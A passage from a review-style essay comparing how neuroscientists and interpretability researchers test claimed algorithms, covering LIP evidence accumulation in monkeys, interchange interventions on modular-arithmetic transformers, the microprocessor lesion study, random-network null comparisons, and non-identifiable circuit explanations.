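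On single trials, the combined signal wandered up and down, and its values on different trials spread further apart over time. The growth of this spread and the correlations between earlier and later values were close to those of a diffusion process. The signal also predicted the monkey's choice and reaction time among trials with the same motion.

If x is a running sum, its value at 550 milliseconds includes everything added by 400 milliseconds, so the earlier value should not improve a prediction that already uses the later one. Steinemann and colleagues also tested this, and found that the earlier signal's predictive power fell sharply once they included the later value. Some predictive power remained, but they recorded only some of the relevant neurons, and a similar amount remained in simulations with a similar sample.

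These results are much stronger evidence for drift diffusion than the average ramps were, at least for the population. They count against the idea that LIP as a whole waits in a neutral state and then switches. They do not show that each neuron ramps, because neurons that jump at different moments could produce similar population activity.

Averaging had also hidden a difference between brain areas. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps produce eye movements, receives signals from LIP and has similar average ramps, so a researcher who compared averages would have assigned the same algorithm to both areas. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, recorded from both at once in two monkeys. On single trials, LIP activity wandered as a running sum should, while the colliculus produced bursts. A 100-millisecond pulse of extra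 motion influenced LIP for several hundred milliseconds but the colliculus only briefly.

### Silencing LIP

Even a perfect match to x would not show that the monkey uses the signal. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested whether two monkeys used it by injecting muscimol, a drug that silences nearby neurons. Electrodes beside the injection confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing.

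Katz and colleagues first measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice across trials with the same motion. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons 0.54. But silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% in six sessions, while silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% in 21 sessions. The LIP reduction was not statistically distinguishable from no change, and the monkeys showed no new preference for either side.

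The LIP injections did affect a task in which the monkeys freely chose between two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the injection 8.88% less often. Each hemisphere's LIP mainly represents the opposite side of the visual scene. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen, 2018) reports larger effects in two other monkeys. Silencing LIP reduced choices of the opposite-side target by 23 to 36% when the monkeys answered with their eyes and by 11 to 12% when they answered with a hand. LIP therefore helps to select where to look, even if it is not necessary for judging motion.

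Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that other neurons had taken over for the silenced ones. They mapped the relevant part of LIP in four monkeys and silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, a virus gave the neurons a receptor that silenced them when the monkey received a different drug. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

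In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions that began with a clear bias, they chose correctly on only about 60% of trials when that target was the correct one, compared with 80 to 100% when the other target was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. It also weakened over successive sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. When Jeurissen and colleagues offered two monkeys treats at the end of sessions, the monkeys still favoured the treat on the unaffected side. They had therefore compensated in the trained task without generally recovering from the inactivation.

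An average over a long session, or over many sessions, could hide such a deficit. A null result after ablation therefore does not rule out that the intact brain uses the area, and redundant pathways cause the same difficulty in artificial networks. But compensation may not explain the result of Katz and colleagues, who looked for changes within and across sessions and found none. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the affected side, to limit help from the other hemisphere, and again saw no clear deficit. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections in this earlier study spared enough neurons for faster compensation, and that its motion display may have discouraged the monkeys from summing evidence over time. However, Katz and colleagues found no deficit with the standard dots either.

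The deficit that Jeurissen and colleagues found was also mainly a bias, while the effects on sensitivity varied between monkeys. One would expect a bias if LIP sums evidence, because the intact hemisphere still represents the evidence for both choices, but also if LIP only helps to select where to look. The temporary deficit is therefore a good reason to think that monkeys normally use LIP in these decisions, but a weak reason to think that they use it to sum evidence.

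### Where the summing happens

Silencing LIP cannot by itself show whether LIP computes x. It could disrupt the choice even if another area computes x and LIP only passes it on, and it might have no effect if LIP does compute x but a parallel route can replace LIP. Zhang, Yin and Yang (2022), in *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex*, therefore looked in LIP for the steps that must come before evidence is summed.

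The two monkeys saw six coloured shapes in a row and then chose a red or a green target. Each shape had a weight that counted for or against the target of its colour. For example, a red shape with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the evidence for the target in a neuron's response field if that target is red, and subtracts 0.5 if it is green. The brain has to combine the shape, its colour and the target's position before adding to the sum.

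The 207 recorded LIP neurons reflected both stages. On average, signals related to a shape's weight appeared after 212 milliseconds in one monkey and 238 in the other, whichever target the shape supported. Signals related to the evidence for the neuron's own target appeared after 682 and 940 milliseconds, respectively. Neurons that strongly encoded one of these two quantities tended to encode the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LIP computes the sum itself, since an area that receives a finished sum has no obvious need for the raw weights.

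This makes local summing more likely but does not establish it, because LIP could inherit both signals. The evidence for the step in between also differs between the two monkeys. Whether the shape's colour matched the colour of the target in the response field affected 47 of 115 neurons in one monkey but only 2 of 92 in the other. Steinemann and colleagues found a similar sequence in the dots task, where some LIP neurons signalled the direction of motion about 100 milliseconds before others began to reflect the sum, and fluctuations in the first group correlated with later fluctuations in the second. They also call this evidence for local summing correlative.

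Stine and colleagues used an intervention to rule out one possible source. They suspected that the superior colliculus applies the bound. If silencing the colliculus on one side raises the bound for the target on the opposite side, the monkey should choose that target less often and more slowly, but its choices should become more sensitive to the motion because it gathers more evidence before choosing. In the formulas above, raising both bounds by 30% at a drift of 0.5 increases accuracy from 73% to 79% and the average time from 0.92 to 1.49.

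All three effects appeared after muscimol. In a fitted model, the bound increased by 31.9%, compared with 6.6% after saline injections, although explaining the choices fully also required a separate bias. Firing in LIP built up for longer and reached 26.4 spikes per second before the choice, up from 20.6. LIP therefore does not depend on the silenced part of the colliculus for its sum, but it could still receive the sum from elsewhere, such as the frontal eye field, which has similar average activity. The experiment is informative about the colliculus because ordinary damage would be unlikely to make the monkey both slower and more sensitive.

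A recent experiment suggests that the way an animal reports its decision determines which LIP neurons carry the summed evidence. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained two monkeys to look at a neutral target when they had decided, and only later at a target that showed their choice. Among 3,566 LIP neurons, largely separate groups carried the timing and the content of the decision, whereas in the standard task one signal predicts both. This separation fits the view that LIP represents evidence as plans for particular eye movements. Fluctuations in the content signal predicted later fluctuations in the timing signal, but this does not show that one group drives the other.

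Strong evidence now indicates that the combined activity of LIP neurons follows a drift-diffusion process on single trials of the dots task and predicts what the monkey will choose and when. Good evidence also indicates that LIP normally influences these choices. Researchers still dispute whether LIP is necessary for them, whether its single neurons ramp or jump, and whether it sums the motion evidence itself or receives the sum from elsewhere. A more direct test of where the sum is computed would be to stimulate only the LIP neurons that signal the direction of motion. If LIP sums their output, a brief burst of stimulation should shift the sum for the rest of the decision. Steinemann and colleagues note that researchers cannot yet target those neurons selectively.

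## Small networks trained on modular arithmetic

Artificial networks are closed systems in which researchers can observe and change every part, as Geiger and colleagues point out. In a monkey's brain, by contrast, electrodes in LIP sample a few hundred neurons at once, and nobody can yet set the running sum to a chosen value. Small networks trained on arithmetic are even easier to study than other artificial networks, because researchers can run them on every possible input and write down several exact algorithms for the task. If researchers can show that any network runs a particular algorithm, they should be able to do so with these small networks.

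### Swapping one hidden variable

Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs a² − b². It could square both numbers and subtract. It could also compute a + b and a − b and multiply them, because a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). The two algorithms give the same output for every input, but an interchange intervention can distinguish between them.

An experimenter runs the network on a source input, a = 7 and b = 3, and copies the activations from the place that supposedly holds a². The experimenter then runs the network on a base input, a = 5 and b = 2, for which the correct output is 21, and puts the copied activations into the same place. If that place holds a² and the network squares and subtracts, it now computes 49 − 4 and should output 45. If the place holds a + b and the network multiplies it by a − b, the sum changes from 7 to 10 while a − b stays at 3, so the output should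 be 30.

The source input must differ from the other input in the variable under test. If a = 5 in both, the predicted output when testing a² would be 21, which the network would also produce if the chosen location had no effect on the output.

Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted:

interchange accuracy = swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's ÷ all swaps tested.

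If this is 100% for every hidden variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that they respond to interventions in matching ways, as implementation requires. The network can still be much messier than the algorithm. For example, the place that holds a² may also receive input from b and correlate with b. But each swap also brings in whatever the source run stored there about b, so the network fails the test if it uses that information.

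Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, tested the two solutions in a one-layer transformer. The transformer took numbers from 0 to 112 and gave its answer modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). They used an automated method to search for directions in the network's activations along which swapping values would have the predicted effect.

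| Variable replaced | Base value | Source value | Predicted output | Interchange accuracy after the attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 25 | 49 | 45 | 98% |
| −b² | −4 | −9 | 16 | 99% |
| a + b | 7 | 10 | 30 | 1% |
| a − b | 3 | 4 | 28 | 1% |

Guessing would succeed about 0.9% of the time. Of these two candidates, the network therefore implements the one that squares and subtracts, although a flexible enough search can produce false positives.

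Ordinary probes gave the same result, decoding a² and −b² perfectly and a + b and a − b almost never. But the successful decoding was weak evidence that the network used those values. In a second network, which computed a² + b and so didn't need b², a linear probe still decoded b² with 100% accuracy throughout training. The probe only requires information about which of 113 numbers b is, because it can map each number to its square. A probe might therefore also decode a² from a network that multiplied a + b by a − b, if that network kept a copy of a. The failure to decode a + b was more informative, since a network that used the sum should contain it.

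Removing information was a less reliable test than swapping it. When Lepori and colleagues erased everything that a linear probe could use to read a + b from the first network, its accuracy fell to 35%, although the swaps had shown no role for a + b. Their method, circuit probing, searches for a subset of a layer's weights whose output groups the inputs by the value of a hypothesised variable. For a² it found a subset with 53% of the weights, and removing these cut accuracy from 100% to under 1%. But losing half of a layer would probably ruin many networks, whatever that half computed. For a + b the method returned an empty subset, which agrees with the swap results.

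### Addition on a circle

In the a² − b² study, the researchers knew both candidate algorithms in advance. Work on a simpler task, adding two numbers modulo a prime, shows what can happen when researchers have not yet considered a rival algorithm.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted these but failed on the rest until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues arrived at this algorithm:

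1. Turn a into an angle wa and b into an angle wb, and store the cosine and sine of each. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. Combine them with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for the sine.
3. For every candidate answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is the correct answer.
4. Repeat for a few frequencies and add the results. The candidate with the highest total wins.

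The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the correct one. It used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14 alone, a candidate 8 away from the correct answer scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same candidate scores 1.4 and the correct answer scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence. The first was that the network's parts were periodic. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, the table of numbers that represents each input, and later layers used five of them. Like the correlations in the brain studies, this shows that the expected ingredients are present but not what the network does with them.

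They also read the mechanism from the weights. The matrix that connects the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these ten directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

Individual neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance, and these neurons affected the output only through that frequency.

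The last evidence came from interventions by Nanda and colleagues. Replacing the activity of those 433 neurons with the formula's values raised the network's error by only 3%. Keeping only the parts of the formula that depend on a + b lowered the error by 77%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activity made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

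Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers detect a change during training that they had not used to identify the algorithm. They measured how well the network would perform with only its five final frequencies, and found that this performance began to improve after about epoch 1,400, thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking.

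These interventions give strong evidence about which quantities the neurons hold and how the output depends on them. They give less direct evidence about step 2, how the network combines two angles into one.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that seemed to carry out that step differently. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which computes from the inputs how much of each to pass on. It multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another, so it can supply the products in step 2. The other had constant attention, which can only add the two inputs' embeddings.

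Both networks learned to place the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues called Nanda's algorithm the clock, because it adds angles as the hour hand does. They called the alternative the pizza, because it works inside the circle, taking the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the line's direction identifies the answer. The midpoint's angle is half the angle required, or half plus 180°. The network's neurons can easily produce absolute values, and it uses these to double the angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

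A 12-hour clock face, with each hour worth 30°, shows the difference:

| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: midpoint's angle, doubled | Pizza: midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 90°, or 3 | 2 × 45° = 90° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 30°, or 1 | 2 × 15° = 30° | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 | 240°, or 8 | no angle | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on opposite numbers, such as 7 and 1 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. Numbers modulo 59 have no exact opposites, but near-opposites still cause errors. The network reduces these errors by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

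The score for a candidate c at a single frequency is

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues derived two measurements from this difference. Distance irrelevance is the variability of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its variability over all pairs. It was 0.85 in the network with ordinary attention and 0.17 in the one with constant attention, where the score depended heavily on a − b. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the output responds to a small change in the first number's embedding and the same change in the second's. The pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses should match. The clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

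A good fit would not have been enough to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with constant attention, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the pizza formula explained 99%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% would have looked like a success. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial scores from each algorithm and found that each formula explained 81% of the variance in the other algorithm's scores. This follows from the extra factor |cos u|, whose average is 2/π and whose average square is 1/2. The squared correlation is therefore (2/π)² ÷ (1/2) = 8/π², or 0.81. The correlation itself is 0.9, about the same as for prediction errors computed with badly mismatched learning rates.

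Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. Networks that kept little tended to use the pizza algorithm and those that kept more tended to use the clock, with a sharp transition between them. Many networks used neither, since only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and among deeper ones the share was 6 to 12%. A careful analysis of one network is therefore poor evidence of how another works, even when both solve the same task perfectly.

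### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the two accounts in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They propose that all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, by which remainders for small divisors can identify a larger number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder gives a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

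Frequencies play a similar role in the networks. In Nanda's network, the frequency k = 14 gives high scores to the correct answer and the candidates 8 and 16 away from it. Another frequency gives high scores to a different set, and only the correct answer belongs to every set. The sets are approximate because the modulus is prime, so it has no divisors except 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this growth in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks.

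Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the clock algorithm does not arise in practice. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention, one frequency at a time. In Zhong's own clock network, these inputs formed the same filled disc as in the pizza network, and two dimensions captured over 99% of their variation. The neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of transformer were nearly indistinguishable on these measures.

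By contrast, when a network received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, its activity formed a torus, the surface of a ring, and depended little on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same algorithm, because the disc is a flattened projection of the torus. Sager and colleagues' networks also took their inputs side by side, and their distance irrelevance was above 0.97 under every training method that produced generalisation, compared with 0.17 for the pizza. This agrees with the torus result but does not test the claim about transformers.

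The geometric evidence is extensive, but it mostly describes the networks' activity. A single account of the transformers also has to explain why Zhong's two networks differed so much in how their outputs responded to each input.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how an account can change between one neuron and the whole network. They studied simple two-layer networks that add the inputs first. Each neuron's contribution to a candidate's score contains the clock's term, cos(w(a + b − c)), multiplied by a pizza-like factor, cos²(w(a − b)/2), along with other terms that act as noise. When the neurons cover all frequencies evenly and their waves are evenly staggered, the noise largely cancels. For modulus p, the total score is then proportional to

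−1 + p/2 if c is the correct answer + p/4 if c = 2a + p/4 if c = 2b,

with all sums taken modulo p. With p = 23, a = 3 and b = 10, the correct answer, 13, scores 10.5. The candidates 6 and 20 score 4.75, and all the others −1. A cosine describes each neuron well, but the network as a whole comes close to a lookup that picks out the right answer, with two smaller false peaks left over from the pizza-like factor. The proof assumes neurons that square their input, unlike the ones He and colleagues trained. But when they switched the trained network to squaring, it still answered every sum correctly.

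### When two descriptions are rivals

Two descriptions compete only if some measurement or intervention would come out differently under each. For a given network and frequency, the clock and pizza algorithms compete. The approximate remainder theorem competes with neither, because it doesn't specify how the network combines the angles. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, which is the same method of exploring a graph whether the programmer stores the waiting points in a queue or a linked list. Causal abstraction allows a network to have descriptions at both levels, since a detailed algorithm can be an abstraction of the network and a coarser algorithm can be an abstraction of the detailed one.

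Which test is adequate also depends on the level of description. Suppose the combined state for 1 + 2 on a clock face is replaced with the one for 10 + 5, which also makes 3. If the network runs the clock algorithm, nothing changes, because the state depends only on the sum. If it runs the pizza algorithm, the midpoint moves towards the centre and the score for 3 falls from 0.97 to 0.26, but 3 still has the highest score. A researcher who checks only the highest-scoring answer would get perfect interchange accuracy in both cases. That would support the coarse claim that this state carries the sum, but it would not favour either algorithm. Comparing the full scores would distinguish the two, and could help to settle whether transformers ever run the clock.

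Coarser claims about a network's algorithm are easier to support because they rule out less. The coarsest claim, "the network adds modulo 113", is true of every successful network and doesn't specify how the network computes the sum. Much of the disagreement about whether clocks and pizzas are "the same algorithm" is about how detailed the comparison should be. Whether any network implements the clock algorithm is a factual question about the detailed level.

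Which level is useful depends on the question. Sager and colleagues changed how a network's training signal was shared among its neurons, and the effective number of neurons in use rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the periodic algorithm stayed the same. This difference can be ignored when explaining how the network adds, but it matters for predicting the effect of damage, because networks that spread the computation across more neurons better tolerated the loss of random neurons.

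### Why larger models are harder

Researchers supported the periodic algorithm by stating it exactly, finding weights that matched it, and showing through interventions that its formulas could replace parts of the network. Distinguishing the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm required measurements designed with a known alternative in mind, and three years later researchers still disagree about that distinction.

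Activity that matches the theory is much easier to find. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of a model that solves small arithmetic problems with variables, shows that one neuron's inputs follow the theoretical wave almost perfectly, and therefore suggests that the model contains the known addition circuit. This match alone would not identify the detailed algorithm, because McCracken and colleagues found similar waves in every type of network they examined.

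Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task. Larger models contain more and bigger circuits, which perform much harder tasks. Researchers also cannot run a language model on every possible text the way they can run an addition network on every pair of numbers.

A more basic obstacle is that nobody can write down the whole algorithm for most real tasks. An interchange test needs one, because the researcher must calculate what the output should be after each swap. Lepori and colleagues therefore used a weaker test when they studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They looked for a circuit that represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Removing the circuit they found in the sixth layer's attention made the model much worse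 at choosing between "is" and "are", while removing equally large random sets of neurons did not. This is good evidence that the model uses the information there, but it doesn't show how the model computes it. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the method found no such circuit for verbs.

Geiger and colleagues could run interchange tests on a language model, BERT, because they chose a task with a known algorithm. The model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and a program that compared the sentences phrase by phrase generated the correct labels. BERT reached 88% accuracy on new examples, and the tests showed that it partly shared the program's causal structure. A simpler network that reached only 46% showed no sign of that structure.

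## Tests on a microprocessor and on random networks

Nobody fully knows which algorithms a monkey's brain or a language model runs, so researchers need systems they already understand to check directly how often their methods go wrong. If a method misdescribes such a system, or finds an algorithm in a system that certainly does not run it, the same finding in a brain or a language model is weaker evidence.

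### A processor studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, so a simulation could give the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", but simulated only the games starting up.

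Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, moves or combines numbers held in a few small stores called registers, then fetches the next instruction. A good method should lead towards that description.

Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that mattered for only one or two games. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong still belongs to some simple part, such as an adder, that has nothing to do with Donkey Kong in particular, and a fourth game might well need it too. A researcher might therefore be wrong to conclude from these tests that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

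They also counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five that they present is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably arises because brightness and the chip's activity both change from one stage of the game to the next.

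Other methods gave results that looked like published brain data. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, but large groups switched together far more often than independent transistors would. Average activity in small regions of the chip had rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. Another analysis tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds results, but missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

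The analysis closest to a search for hidden variables compressed the activity of all the transistors into six time courses and compared these with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some of the six closely tracked the clock that paces the chip, and one tracked the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are correct, because the chip uses both signals, but they reveal almost nothing about how the chip executes an instruction. A correlation with a real variable can therefore be uninformative about the algorithm.

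The microprocessor results may not apply to brains. Neurons are noisy, slow and massively parallel, each has far more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved rather than being engineered. Brain areas may also be more specialised, which would make tuning curves more meaningful. Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences and advise caution in generalising, but they argue that the chip should be the easier case because it is small and deterministic, has one type of transistor, and allows any experiment. Their argument is reasonable for the lesions and the correlations, but it doesn't show that the methods fail equally badly on brains.

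A more important limitation here is that Jonas and Kording mostly explored the data without a hypothesis about the algorithm, and used games that engage many parts of the chip at once. They concede that the lesions would have been more informative with a task that isolated one operation, and that the right hypothesis would be fairly easy to test if someone had it. The study is therefore good evidence against inferring an algorithm from tuning curves and lesions, but weaker evidence against experiments that compare two specified algorithms.

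### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found voxels whose signal significantly predicted the emotional content. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. If a scan has 10,000 voxels and each has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, about ten will appear significant by chance.

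*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, reports a similar demonstration with an untrained version of the language model BERT, whose weights were set at random. Many components of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% level without correction for multiple comparisons. A simple probe also predicted sentiment from the activations more accurately than chance.

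A correction for multiple tests would remove the stray correlations, as it does for the salmon, but the probe would still succeed because random layers scramble a sentence without erasing it. A review that contains "terrible" still produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful", and the probe learns the difference. Sentiment is present in the random network in the weak sense that someone can decode it, just as someone can decode objects from the retina.

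The remedy proposed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to compare the trained network with null systems, meaning systems known not to run the algorithm. Researchers put the same architecture through the same analysis many times with fresh random weights, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks).

The smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 random networks and about 0.01 with 100. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's session permutation uses the same logic but replaces random weights with sessions from other days.

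The paper applies this test to three published kinds of result, using 100 random networks each time.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review, from BERT | every layer clearly better | no layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word, from BERT | clearly better, best in the middle layers | only the middle layers significantly better |
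| Location of a named place, from Pythia-160M | far better, even before the first layer | final layers clearly better |

For sentiment, then, a successful probe is almost as likely in an untrained network as in a trained one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. BERT may still encode sentiment, since its later layers did increasingly better than random ones, and a more sensitive test might detect the difference.

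The third row shows why the choice of null system matters. Pythia is a family of language models, and the random versions kept the trained word embeddings. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The comparison therefore isolates what the trained layers add, whereas randomising the embeddings as well would have tested the whole network. Researchers can also build a null system by randomising a single layer, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained copy. Each rules out a different alternative, but none rules out a rival algorithm that training might also produce.

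### Two ways for several explanations to fit

Better statistics cannot help if several explanations fit all the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could, in principle, single out one value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if only one candidate passes the tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two ways an explanation can fail to be identifiable.

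One problem is underspecification, which means that too many explanations fit the data. For example, many probes can fit the same activations but may disagree about new sentences. Researchers can reduce the problem by restricting which explanations they allow, such as by using only linear probes.

The other is overdetermination, in which the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Several causal explanations are then true but incomplete. The remedy is to intervene in more ways, and a network with two internal units, A and B, illustrates why. Both units copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

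| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher could conclude that the network does not use that unit. If the researcher looks instead for a small set of units that can do the job alone, either A or B qualifies. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help to choose between them, because they are symmetric. But setting either unit to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, and only an explanation that includes both units predicts this. An interchange intervention would show the same thing, but only when the copied value is 1.

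Large networks have this problem too. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that ablating apparently important parts of a language model often had little effect, because other parts compensated. They called this the hydra effect. Monkeys similarly recovered after Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP, but they needed a few hundred trials, whereas a language model with fixed weights can compensate within a single run. The revealing intervention was easy to find in the two-unit network, but in a large model a backup may matter only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will expose it.

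### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how bad the problem can get in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They used networks small enough that they could list nearly all the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

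They first looked for circuits (subsets of the network's units and connections that compute XOR correctly on their own), then for ways to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 consistent labellings each. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and using interchange interventions to find units that could play the role of each formula's hidden variables. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

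As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between formulas and units rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. The same search found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

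These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found that four fitted perfectly. The simplest two are

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not [(A and B) or not (A or B)].

Both formulas fit the same units. They describe the same steps and differ only in whether a unit's high value counts as 1 or 0. The other two formulas form a similar pair, with one redundant step. So the four formulas describe two algorithms.

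Some of the labellings also differ only on cases that never arise. In one circuit, a unit receives two signals, "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". The search labels the unit either as "at least one of these signals is on" or as a copy of the first signal. The labels disagree only when the second signal is on and the first is off, which is impossible because if neither input is 1, they are not both 1. An experimenter could force that combination and see which label holds.

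Even with these deductions, more than one algorithm and several locations for the same variable remain in the simplest possible case. That matters because the interchange tests were perfect and nearly exhaustive, which they never are in a language model. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Those explanations need not be false, because a network that computes XOR by accident still computes it by some series of steps.

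### An intervention that opens a new route

Interventions can also create the effect that they seem to discover. In large networks a variable is often spread over many units, so researchers look for a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of units, and swap only the network's position along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong with a network of three hidden units that simply copies its input x:

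h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The network carries x to the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x, but the output doesn't depend on h₁. The output does depend on h₂, but h₂ is 0 for every input. Suppose a researcher takes the component along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally from a run with x = 5 and swaps it into a run with x = 1. The swap raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each unit. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2h₂ + h₃ = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

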